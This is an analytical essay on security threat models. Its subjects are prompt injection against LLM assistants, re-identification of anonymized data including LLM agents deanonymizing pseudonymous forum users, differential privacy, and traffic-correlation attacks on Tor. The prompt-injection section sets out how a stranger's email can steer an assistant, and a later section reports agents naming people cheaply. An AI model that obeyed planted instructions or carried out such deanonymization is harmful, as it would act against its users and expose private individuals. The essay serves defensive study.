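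A capability model, however, doesn't indicate which attacks are likely. A small newspaper that knows a foreign intelligence service could plant an employee in its office might spend its whole budget on background checks while criminals guess its passwords. RAND's top security level would likewise be a waste of money for any company that no state is determined to rob. The absence of attacks wouldn't reveal the waste, because the company couldn't tell whether its defenses had deterred attackers or nobody had planned to attack.

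This drawback is smaller when a defense works against a whole class of attacks at little extra expense. Encrypting all traffic protects against every eavesdropper on the network, so defenders don't need to know how many there are.

### Prompt injection as a test

MITRE uses "prompt injection" both for users who type malicious instructions into a language model themselves (direct) and for attackers who plant instructions in text that the model will read (indirect). The timeline allows a comparison of the two approaches:

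| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens its language model GPT-3 to outside developers |
| May 2021 | MITRE creates a tactic for gaining access to AI models |
| May 2022 | Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble discovers prompt injection |
| Early 2023 | People use it in minor attacks on ChatGPT, Bard and similar chatbots |
| October 2023 | MITRE creates the ATLAS entry for it |

The encyclopedia article *Prompt injection* gives the dates of the discovery and the first attacks, and the ATLAS dates come from MITRE's data. The catalog lagged the discovery by 17 months and the first attacks by several months. MITRE (2023) announced the new entries in November, citing cases such as MathGPT, an app that used GPT-3 to answer math questions. Someone had used prompt injection to get the app's secret key for GPT-3, which an attacker could have used to run up charges on the app's account.

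Could an access-based model have predicted this? Consider an email assistant built on GPT-3:

1. Anyone can send the user an email, so a stranger can put text in front of the model.
2. The model receives the email and the developer's instructions as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them.
3. The model often follows instructions that it finds in its text.
4. A stranger may therefore be able to instruct the assistant to do anything the assistant has permission to do.

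Developers could have known all of this in 2020, about two years before Cefalu's discovery. Programmers had seen the same pattern in databases since the 1990s, when attackers began typing commands into forms meant for data.

The prediction is easier to make in hindsight, though. It depends on the second and third steps, which are facts about how the system works rather than about the attacker's access. MITRE had a category for access to models in 2021, but that alone didn't lead anyone to add prompt injection. Someone using an access-based model could have spotted the risk earlier by asking what a stranger's text might do. Predicting how often the attack would succeed would still have required experiments.

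The catalog added evidence about which form of injection attackers were using. Its July 2026 data lists direct injection as "Realized" and indirect injection as still "Demonstrated". That label isn't a good reason for a defender to relax about the indirect form, because the catalog's deepfake label lags behind the evidence recorded for it.

### Combining the two

MITRE has since reduced the delay with monthly ATLAS releases and a process for reporting quickly on major incidents, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. Faster updates still can't cover an attack before it is first reported, so several methods add reasoning about what could happen.

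The 2022 paper on enterprise architecture describes a method from the US Defense and Homeland Security departments. Analysts list threat actions that attackers have used, then score each defense on how well it protects against, detects and helps the organization recover from each action. The resulting map shows gaps and overlaps, and a second map shows which actions are common. Although the list comes from observed attacks, analysts must judge what each defense can do in order to score it.

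Schechter and colleagues give capability reasoning a larger role. Their example is an invented ankle monitor that warns of strokes. The manufacturer's team draws an attack tree for stealing a patient's location and matches its nodes to ATT&CK techniques where it can. A threat with no match stays in the tree. Separately, the team collects techniques that attackers have used against the same cloud platform or against medical companies. It then sets priorities by comparing the two lists:

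| | Could not happen to this system | Could happen to this system |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have not done it | low | medium |
| Attackers have done it | medium | high |

The lower-left cell helps the team check its reasoning. If an attack has worked elsewhere but the analysis rules it out here, the team reviews the defenses that supposedly prevent it.

Prompt injection would have been in the upper-right cell in the summer of 2022. Medium priority was reasonable for a chatbot that could only produce text, since a successful attack might yield little more than an embarrassing answer, but it would have been too low for an assistant with permission to send money. Schechter and colleagues tell analysts to consider the impact of threats in this cell carefully, which for an AI agent means starting with what it has permission to do.

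## Anonymized data and attackers with outside information

An attacker can misuse published data without breaking into any system, as long as they know enough about the people in it to tell whose record is whose. An organization that removes the names from its records and calls them anonymous has therefore chosen an adversary model, often without noticing, in which the attacker knows nothing else about those people.

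### A twenty-dollar voter list

In the 1990s, most American states collected records of hospital visits, and many shared copies without names. These copies often included each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which listed the same three facts with each voter's name and address. By matching the voter list to the hospital records, she found the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of the state, according to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this kind of matching a *linkage attack*.

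ZIP code, birth date and sex can together identify a person because they form so many combinations. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so with two sexes and a century of birth dates there were 5 × 2 × 36,500 = 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. If voters were spread evenly across them, about 86% would have a combination to themselves. Sweeney (2000) estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* that the same three facts probably made 87% of the US population unique in 1990.

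Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got only 61% for the same year and 63% for 2000. Golle couldn't explain the gap for certain, but suspected that the 1990 data by ZIP code were too coarse, since they grouped ages into five-year ranges. The lower figure is probably the better one to quote, because Golle describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Here are the shares for 2000, by how much an attacker knows in addition to a person's sex:

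| Birth date | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Even if you are unique, an attacker can find you only if your name is also on some list. In a later test, Sweeney tried to name 579 volunteers who had given these three facts to a public genome project. She named 241 of them (42%), and 97% of those names were right if nicknames count (Schneier, 2013, *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*).

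The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* responded that Sweeney's work was important but not an indictment of de-identification. Golle's table gives this view some support, since almost no one is unique when the year of birth is published instead of the full date. But the table covers an attacker who knows only three facts.

### Hiding in a group

Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati turned this remedy into a standard called *k-anonymity*. The publisher first decides which columns an attacker could look up elsewhere, such as ZIP code and birth date, which are called *quasi-identifiers*. The publisher then makes them less detailed until every combination of values that appears in the table is shared by at least k people.

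These six patients come from an example in Sweeney's paper, with race left out and birth dates reduced to years. The table is 2-anonymous:

| ZIP code | Born | Sex | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02138 | 1965 | F | hypertension |
| 02138 | 1965 | F | hypertension |
| 02138 | 1964 | F | obesity |
| 02138 | 1964 | F | chest pain |
| 02139 | 1964 | M | obesity |
| 02139 | 1964 | M | short of breath |

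An attacker who knows that a neighbor born in 1965 is one of the patients can't tell which of the top two rows is hers, but learns that she has hypertension, because both rows list it.

A publisher can prevent this by also requiring each group to contain different problems, as the group of women born in 1964 already does. Suppose one of those women took the same complaint to a second clinic, which publishes its own 2-anonymous table, and the two women who match her description there have obesity and asthma. An attacker who knows that she visited both clinics can conclude that her problem is obesity, because it is the only problem that appears for her group in both tables. Both tables met the standard, and neither clinic could have found the risk by checking only its own table.

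Both attacks succeed because the publisher guessed wrong about what the attacker knows. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, object to making any such guess. Any fact an attacker knows about a person can help identify that person, and different attackers know different facts, so a publisher cannot safely treat any column as a non-identifier.

### The Netflix ratings

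In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to predict ratings. It had replaced the subscribers' names with random numbers. Netflix told contestants that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings and the dates of those ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, because it was a small sample and Netflix had altered some of it.

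Narayanan and Shmatikov imagined an attacker who knows a few films that somebody rated, perhaps from a chat at work. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. **Score every record.** A record earns points for each of those films if it has a similar rating on a similar date. The points are weighted by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
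2. **Rank the records** by score.
3. **Require a gap.** Accept the top record only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise, report no match.

Requiring a gap between the best and second-best match scores guards against false matches. Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the best match might be a stranger with similar taste. To test the safeguard, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and reran the algorithm, which usually reported correctly that the target was missing.

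| What the attacker knows | Records identified |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings (2 may be wrong), with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings (2 may be wrong) of films outside the 500 most rated, without dates | 84% |

K-anonymity would not have helped much. Most subscribers had nobody else in the data with even a roughly similar list of films, so making their records look alike would have destroyed most of the data the contestants needed. Netflix's alterations didn't help either. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two acquaintances in the data and compared their records with the originals. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

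The percentages in the table come from simulations in which the attacker knew an imprecise version of part of the target's own record. Real outside information is messier. To test the attack with such information, the researchers took a few dozen users of IMDb, a website where people rate films publicly, and looked for them in the Netflix data. They found two matches, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. No one confirmed the matches, though gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. One of the records suggested its owner's political and religious views, which the public ratings had not revealed. The test shows that the attack can work on real people, but not what share of IMDb users it would identify.

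### Why no useful release is safe against everything

In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful release can guarantee that nobody will learn anything about a person from it that they couldn't have learned without it. A publisher might hope for this guarantee because it requires no guesses about the attacker.

In her example, a woman named Terry keeps her height secret, and an attacker knows only that Terry is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little from this alone. But if somebody publishes the average heights of women by nationality, the attacker can calculate Terry's height by subtracting two inches from the Lithuanian average.

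The general proof works the same way. A release is useful only if people learn something new from it. An attacker could hold Terry's secret in encrypted form, with that new fact as the key, and would be able to read the secret only after the release. Such an attacker is contrived, but a standard that allows for *any* outside knowledge has to cover this case too.

The example is useful because Terry need not be Lithuanian or have taken part in the survey, so leaving her out would not have protected her. Dwork therefore proposed a weaker promise, that a release should reveal almost nothing about you that it wouldn't have revealed without your data.

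### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* makes that promise precise. Let M be a procedure that takes a data set and produces a release with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible releases,

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].**

Whatever the attacker sees, it would have been nearly as likely if your record had been different. (In the general form of a security claim, ε was the attacker's largest acceptable chance of success. Here it limits how much one record can change the odds.)

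*Randomized response*, a survey method older than the definition of differential privacy, is the simplest example. Each person asked a sensitive question, such as "Have you ever cheated on your taxes?", secretly flips a coin. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have cheated say "yes" with probability 0.75, and those who haven't say it with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

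The survey can still estimate the share p of people who have cheated, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5p. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate for p is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 30%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. The standard error would be about half that if everyone had answered truthfully.

Now suppose an attacker sees one person's answer. How much it reveals depends on what the attacker believed before:

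| Belief that the person cheated | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% |

In every row, the odds change by a factor of three. That limit on what one answer can reveal holds even if the attacker knows the truth about everyone else in the survey and has unlimited computing power. Class C therefore includes attackers with any outside information, so the publisher doesn't have to guess which columns an attacker could look up.

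For published counts, an agency usually collects true answers and adds noise to the totals. Because one person changes a count by at most 1, a standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by about ten people, which hardly matters for a state but can make the count for a single street useless. This method also assumes that the agency keeps the true answers safe. Randomized response doesn't need that assumption because nobody collects the true answers.

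Losses from several releases add up. If one release has a loss of ε₁ and another has ε₂, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Someone who answers the tax question five times with fresh coins has a total loss of 5 × 1.1 = 5.5, and five "yes" answers multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises an attacker's belief from 10% to 96%. A publisher has to set a total budget for ε and stop releasing data when it runs out. This limits what the publisher can release, but the two clinics had no comparable way to calculate what their tables would reveal together.

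The definition leaves several kinds of harm uncovered:

- It doesn't prevent conclusions about people in general, so Terry's height still comes out.
- It protects one record at a time. If five relatives share a trait, the limit for the whole family is 5ε.
- A large ε promises very little. At ε = 10, the odds can change by a factor of about 22,000.

### The dispute over the 2010 Census

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed counts without revealing anyone's answers. In 2010 it swapped some households' records between places and then published more than 150 billion statistics, many for single *blocks*, the smallest areas on its maps. It treated tables of counts as safer than individual records. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), by current and former Bureau staff and outside researchers, tested that assumption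 by reconstructing individual records from the tables.

Reconstructing residents' records from published tables is easy for one census block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows a single resident, who is white. Another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers treated every published count as an equation and used a computer to search for a list of people that satisfied all of them. They then checked how different another valid list could be. Anyone can confirm from public data that in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of sexes, age ranges, races and ethnicities fits the tables.

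These records have no names. To add them, an attacker needs a file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and can then look up each person's race and ethnicity in the reconstruction. Abowd and colleagues tried this with commercial files from around 2010, and with a more accurate file taken from the census itself. They also tried simply guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block:

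| Share of matches that were correct | Commercial files | Census-quality file |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Guessing from the block | 45.9% | 76.6% |

Critics including Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper had argued that the attack did no better than guessing, and the table supports this for the population as a whole. Abowd and colleagues reply that an average doesn't show which people are at risk. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is white is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident. The attack was 95% accurate for 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbors in this way, were the only person of their sex and age range in the block, and lived in blocks where only one list of residents fits the published tables. The tables could not have exposed these people if their own answers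 had not been in the census.

In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are white, so a stranger can confidently guess a resident's race whether or not she filled in the form. By Dwork's comparison, that guess doesn't violate her privacy in the sense that differential privacy protects.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) challenged an earlier version of the claim, in which the Bureau said it could re-identify as many as 179 million people. One area of Wyoming had 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29. The tables give their exact ages for the whole area but not by block, so there are 308,880 ways to assign the ages. Muralidhar made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age range and matched each reconstruction to an invented file of names, and no record got the same name all ten times.

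This is a good objection to any claim that depends on exact ages, but a weaker one to the later claim about 97 million people, which uses age ranges. Muralidhar's own example fixes each man's block, race and ethnicity and leaves only his exact age open. If a man is the only one aged 25 to 29 on his block, an attacker who knows his approximate age needs no further detail to single him out.

*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) adds that reconstructing a block often just means writing out its tables as a list, and that the Bureau didn't try to sort people into households. Both points are fair, but the ease of the attack is hardly reassuring. The stronger reason for doubt is that the experiment revealed little about anyone. It recovered race and ethnicity, which acquaintances often know already. Abowd and colleagues suggest that other tables could expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child,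 but they didn't test this. Their experiment did re-identify people, but only about 1% of the population, and the facts it revealed are seldom secret.

### A ban on noise

The Census Bureau switched to noise based on differential privacy for the 2020 Census (*Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce set a new policy in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*. Desfontaines reproduces its main rules in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The Bureau must prefer *coarsening*, such as rounding or merging categories, may withhold figures only as a last resort, and may not add noise to anything. The order's stated primary objective is accurate and objective information.

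Noise does make small counts less accurate, so the aim is reasonable. But exact totals for merged categories are safe only if attackers lack the missing piece. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four businesses, the Bureau publishes only combined totals. With made-up numbers, they might look like this:

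| | Brewing | Bottling | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | hidden | hidden | 50 |
| South Bend | hidden | hidden | 60 |
| Published total | 75 | 35 | 110 |

Many sets of numbers fit these totals. But suppose the company that owns the North Bend brewery tells its shareholders that it employs 30 people there. Anyone who knows this can use the totals to work out that the North Bend bottler has 20 employees, the South Bend brewery has 45, and the South Bend bottler has 15.

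The Bureau could avoid this by publishing fewer totals. Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the order may reduce the data available for redrawing voting districts and other uses.

### Language models and pseudonyms

The Netflix attack needed structured data on ratings and dates. Most of what people reveal about themselves online is ordinary text, which until recently a human investigator had to read. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do the investigator's work.

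Researchers took 338 Hacker News forum users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent named 226 of them correctly, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A larger test involved finding a known person's account among about 89,000. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, the language-model method found 45% of the accounts, while a version of the algorithm used to re-identify people in Netflix's data found 0.1%.

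These rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide, since everyone in both tests had chosen to make the connection public. In a smaller test on people who had not done so, the agent seems to have identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions. As with the Netflix data, people who reveal more are easier to find. Among Reddit users who discussed films in different forums, the method linked 3% of those who mentioned one film in common across the forums and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

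In 2025, Du and colleagues found that AI agents could infer personal details from pseudonymous posts with 85% to 92% accuracy. The agents use the same clues a skilled person would notice, so the main change is the lower price. Many people who post under a pseudonym have relied on an adversary model in which nobody would spend hours investigating them. That assumption is much weaker when an agent can do the work for a few dollars per person.

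Lermen and colleagues write that k-anonymity and differential privacy don't account for such attacks. They are right about k-anonymity, since nobody can list the quasi-identifiers in years of conversation. The guarantee for a differentially private statistic still holds against an attacker with a language model, because it assumes no limit on what the attacker knows or can compute. But it doesn't apply to posts that people publish in full. To protect those posts, websites can limit bulk downloads, and AI companies can try to block misuse. The researchers are pessimistic about blocking, because each step of the attack looks like ordinary summarizing or searching.

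## The attacker Tor does not defend against

A website receives the network address of anyone who connects to it, even someone writing under a pseudonym. Tor hides this address by passing traffic through three *relays*, which are volunteer-run computers. As of May 2026, Tor had about 10,000 relays and 3 million daily users, according to Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *InstantCoFFEA*.

### Three relays

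Suppose Alice wants to read Bob's website. Her Tor software picks three relays, agrees on a separate key with each, and wraps her request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the rest. The path through the three relays is called a *circuit*.

| Relay | Receives traffic from | Sends it to |
|---|---|---|
| Guard (entry) | Alice | middle relay |
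| Middle | guard | exit |
| Exit | middle relay | Bob's website |

The guard's operator can see Alice's address but not what she is reading. The exit's operator can see that somebody is reading Bob's website but not who. Bob sees only the exit's address.

### What the designers left out

Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson (2004) assume that Tor's attacker can watch some fraction of the network's traffic, can create, change, delete or delay traffic, and controls some of the relays. Theoretical work on anonymity usually assumes an attacker who watches the whole network, and they write that Tor "does not protect against such a strong adversary".

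Their list of non-goals includes a broader exclusion, *end-to-end timing attacks*, in which someone who sees a connection enter and leave Tor matches the two. The attacker only needs to watch both ends of a circuit, so one who watches a tenth of the traffic can do this to any circuit that crosses that tenth at both ends. Dingledine and colleagues wanted to stop attackers from working out where to look, but did not expect to stop one who already suspected that Alice was talking to Bob and could watch both of them.

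Tor's designers accepted this weakness because the known defenses delay traffic or add to it. An anonymity system hides its users among each other, so if slowness drives some away, the rest are less protected. The designers therefore called usability a security requirement. On the early network, CNN's front page took a median of 2.8 seconds to load through Tor, compared with 0.3 seconds without it.

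The exclusion also simplified the design. A dishonest relay could alter data so that an accomplice further along would recognize it. Checking the data at every relay would prevent this but use more bandwidth or reveal the length of the path. Tor checks data only at the ends of a connection, because accomplices at both ends could match the traffic by timing anyway.

### The price of resisting this attacker

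In 1981 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed *mix networks*, which delay messages to provide stronger anonymity. A mix might collect 100 messages of equal size, remove a layer of encryption from each, shuffle them, and send them all out together. Someone watching both sides of the mix learns only that Alice's message is one of the 100. If one message arrives per second, the average message waits about 50 seconds at each mix. That delay is acceptable for email but too long for a web page that needs dozens of exchanges.

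Even a mix network can fail to hide who is writing to whom if users keep writing to the same people. Suppose it has 10,000 users, and each batch goes to Bob, who always gets a message from Alice, and 99 others chosen at random. The first batch leaves the attacker with 100 possible recipients for Alice's message. Only about one of the other 99 will also appear in the second batch, and by the third Bob is probably the only one left. Dingledine and colleagues acknowledge that slow networks have this weakness when traffic is heavy and users' habits are distinctive.

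Users can send dummy messages to hide when they send real ones, but this uses bandwidth. In 2018, Debajyoti Das, Sebastian Meiser, Esfandiar Mohammadi and Aniket Kate proved that no system can combine strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth use against an attacker who watches the whole network.

Tor's designers chose low delay and low bandwidth use, so they had to give up strong anonymity against this attacker. If messages take at most ℓ seconds to arrive, whoever wrote to Bob must have sent something in the last ℓ seconds, and the attacker can rule out everyone who didn't. All users stay under suspicion only if each sends roughly one message, real or dummy, every ℓ seconds. That is 24 messages a day per user with a delay of an hour, and 86,400 with a delay of one second.

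### Matching the two ends

Encryption hides what packets contain but not when they travel or how many there are. Loading a web page produces bursts and pauses, and Tor's relays pass them on quickly, so the pattern leaving the exit resembles the one that reached the guard. Tor's designers reported that its key exchange had passed a preliminary analysis against a Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the entire network. That analysis doesn't cover timing, because the standard Dolev–Yao model doesn't represent it.

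To see how much timing reveals, suppose an attacker watches each end for 20 seconds and notes whether each second was busy or quiet. If busy and quiet seconds are equally likely, an unrelated connection has the same pattern with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Congestion distorts real patterns, so the attacker must tolerate some mismatches. Allowing up to three mismatches raises the chance of a false match to about one in 800.

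Researchers have mostly tried to tolerate this distortion without accepting so many false matches. RAPTOR, published by Yixin Sun and colleagues in 2015, used a standard statistical measure of correlation. According to *DeepCorr* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018), it told 50 connections apart well but needed about 100 megabytes and five minutes of traffic from each.

Nasr and colleagues trained a neural network, DeepCorr, to recognize how Tor distorts traffic. They visited 50,000 popular websites through Tor, recorded both ends of each connection, and used half of the recordings for training and half for testing. When DeepCorr had to pick the single best match for each connection, it was right 96% of the time after about 900 packets, compared with 4% for RAPTOR, an earlier method. In a harder test with 300 packets, DeepCorr found about 80% of the true pairs while accepting one in 1,000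 false pairs. Earlier methods found less than 5% of the true pairs at the same error rate.

### Too many candidates

An error rate of one in 1,000 is still far too high for an attacker who wants to identify everybody. Hong and colleagues simulated an attacker whose relays supply about 1% of Tor's bandwidth. In ten minutes this attacker sees 13,889 connections at the guard side and 36,300 at the exit side, which makes about 504 million possible pairs, of which only 352 are real.

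At DeepCorr's rates, the attacker would identify about 282 of the real pairs but also report 504,000 false ones, so only about one reported match in 1,800 would be correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.8 million for half of the matches to be correct.

The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains Tor, made this objection in 2014 to an attack that used network operators' traffic records. *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the attack picked out a wrong connection in 6 of 90 trials, each with about 900 candidates. A real search could involve millions of candidates.

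Newer methods have weakened the objection but not removed it. Hong and colleagues score methods by the share of reported matches that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Their own method scored 0.96 when every connection had a partner and 0.53 in the realistic simulation. RAPTOR, DeepCorr and a later system, DeepCoFFEA, also did worse in the realistic simulation. But random guessing would score less than one in a million there, so a method that scores 0.53 is still a serious threat. The test traffic came from automated website visits, and the study didn't cover Conflux, a newer Tor feature that splits a connection across circuits. *RECTor* (2025) also included connections without partners, but only 500 on each side.

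The number of candidates matters much less to an attacker who already has a suspect, which is the kind of attacker Tor's designers said they couldn't stop. If the police think there is a 10% chance that Alice is behind a particular connection, a match at DeepCorr's rates raises that chance to about 99%.

### Who sees both ends

An attacker has to see both ends of a circuit before matching them. Tor picks relays roughly in proportion to their bandwidth, so an attacker with a fraction f of the entry capacity and g of the exit capacity sees both ends of about f·g of circuits. In the simulation above, the attacker saw 1.0% of entries and 2.6% of exits. The product, 0.026%, is close to the simulated 0.024%.

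Real attackers have had much larger shares. *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* quotes a report on an operator known as KAX17, which at one point had a 16% chance of being a user's entry relay and up to a 5% chance of being the exit. Together, these would put it in both positions on up to 0.8% of circuits. Shares can also change fast. SecurityWeek reported that in 2020 another operator went from 4% of exit capacity to over 22% in less than a month.

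A small share of circuits can still expose most users eventually, because each user builds many. If f and g are both 10% and Alice picks a new entry relay every time, each circuit carries a 1% risk. Tor therefore adopted *entry guards*, relays that a user keeps for a long time. Here is the chance that the attacker has seen both ends of at least one of Alice's circuits:

| Circuits built | New entry each time | One permanent guard |
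|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

On average, 1% of circuits are exposed with or without a permanent guard. But with one, nine users in ten are never exposed, while the tenth has 10% of their circuits exposed. This is a good trade for a whistleblower, for whom a single exposure could be disastrous.

The benefit shrinks when users change guards. In 2013 Tor users kept three guards and replaced each after 30 to 60 days, or about 12 guards in six months. If each guard has a 10% chance of belonging to the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

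Johnson, Wacek and colleagues (2013), in *Users Get Routed*, estimated the risk by replaying six months of Tor's history with simulated users. Their attacker supplied 100 mebibytes per second, about as much as some volunteers supplied, and put five-sixths of it into a guard. Every type of user they modeled had more than an 80% chance of exposure within six months. A user took a median of 50 to 60 days to pick the attacker's guard but less than two and a half days to pick the attacker's exit.

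Network operators can watch Tor traffic without running relays, because traffic to and from relays crosses their cables. Johnson and colleagues modeled users in five large European networks, with each group watched by the single operator best placed to do so. In the worst location, 46% of typical users were exposed on the first day, while fewer than half were exposed within three months in the best location. These figures assume that the attacker always correctly matches the traffic at both ends of a connection, so they measure opportunities to identify users rather than successful identifications.

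RAPTOR also showed that these network operators can collect a larger share of traffic than they see on an ordinary day, because Internet routes shift over time and an operator can manipulate them to attract traffic.

In Hong and colleagues' 2026 simulation, the best-placed single network observed both ends of 2.9% of circuits, and the Amsterdam Internet exchange, where many networks hand traffic to each other, observed both ends of 12.9%. The exchange observed about 20% of entries and 47% of exits, which would give 9.5% if the two were independent, but they are correlated, so the simulated figure is higher.

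### Hidden websites and cheap records

Tor can also hide the location of a website, which is then called an *onion service*. Anyone who knows the site's address can connect to it through Tor, so an attacker can create a recognizable pattern at one end and only has to watch for it at the other. The risk then depends on one fraction instead of the product of two.

Lee and colleagues tested this using the rough traffic summaries that network operators routinely keep for maintenance. A typical summary gives one total per minute, based on one packet in every 1,000. They could identify an onion service's server by downloading files from the service in a controlled pattern and finding the same pattern in the summaries. Merely asking the service to open connections worked about as well.

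The researchers also found an attack that doesn't require the attacker to send anything. When an onion service is overloaded, Tor makes visitors solve puzzles and publishes their difficulty. An attacker can compare changes in that difficulty with changes in traffic at different addresses. In experiments, the researchers identified their own servers this way, using traffic from the live network as background.

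### The German cases

In September 2024, German reporters revealed that police had identified Tor users through timing analysis. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, reviewed some of the reporters' documents. According to his blog post *Law enforcement undermines Tor* (marx.wtf, 2024), the documents showed four successes in one investigation, two of them against users of Ricochet, a messaging app built on onion services. *Dark web* (Linow and Muno, 2024) reports that police tracked down an operator of Boystown, a child abuse site, in 2021.

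The Tor Project published its reply in *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024). It had not seen the documents, but thought the attack on one Ricochet user had probably worked like this:

1. The attacker repeatedly contacts the target, whose software builds a new circuit each time.
2. Eventually a circuit uses one of the attacker's relays right next to the target's guard. A traffic pattern confirms that the circuit is the target's, and the relay sees the guard's address.
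3. The attacker uses connection records to find out who was connected to that guard while the target was online.

For the last step, a Frankfurt court ordered the phone company Telefónica to report every customer who connected to a particular relay. The order allowed up to three months, but police needed only a few days.

The Tor Project said the Ricochet user had an old version without *Vanguards*, a protection Tor's developers had since introduced. Vanguards applies the idea of entry guards to the next relay in the circuit, so an attacker who contacts the target repeatedly no longer gets a new relay in that position each time. Ricochet's maintained successor has had it since June 2022. The Tor Project also said it had removed thousands of bad relays since the attacks, which it dated to 2019–2021.

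Marx objected that the police had also identified two ordinary onion services. In October the Tor Project replied that, given the dates, these had probably lacked Vanguards too. That is plausible, but nobody has published enough evidence to settle it. Vanguards also wouldn't stop the attacks by Lee and colleagues, which don't depend on finding the guard first.

Screening new relays also has limits, because a relay's configuration can change later. In October 2026, marx.wtf reported that attackers had reconfigured 333 existing relays and turned some into exits, which let them read unencrypted email.

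### Was the exclusion a good decision?

Leaving out an attacker who can watch both ends of a connection was probably the right choice in 2004. Tor could not have truthfully promised to resist that attacker without becoming too slow for browsing. The early network had 32 relays and several hundred users. Its growth to 3 million users a day supports the idea that speed would attract people for others to hide among, but it doesn't show how many would have tolerated a slower system.

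The exclusion helps users only if they know about it. The Tor Project's public assurances in 2024 included the sentence "Both the client and the onion service maintain anonymity", which does not mention the exclusion. Linow and Muno concluded that this was no longer true in such absolute terms. Even when a technical paper states an exclusion clearly, a journalist can misunderstand what the software does.

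The advice should also depend on the user. Marx saw no evidence that police could identify people who only browse with Tor, but operators of onion services have more reason to worry. So do news organizations that receive leaks through onion services, because a large upload is easy to spot on a service that usually has little traffic.

The exclusion's other weakness is that Tor's design, according to Lee and colleagues, assumes watching enough of the network is too expensive for most attackers. Network operators now routinely collect records that could be used for this, and Marx describes a company, Team Cymru, that offers them free threat detection in exchange for such data. A data-sharing agreement may soon give an attacker what once required a state's resources. Tor's developers can't escape the trade-off among anonymity, delay and bandwidth, but they can still make particular attacks harder,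 as they did with Vanguards. Lee and colleagues also suggest periodically changing an onion service's network address and altering the puzzle system so that it reveals less about traffic.

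## Two meanings of "threat model"

In security, a threat model sets limits on an attacker, which is why Tor's designers could name the attacker they left out. Much writing on AI risk uses the phrase differently. LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, collects posts on a page called *Threat Models (AI)*, which defines a threat model as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out".

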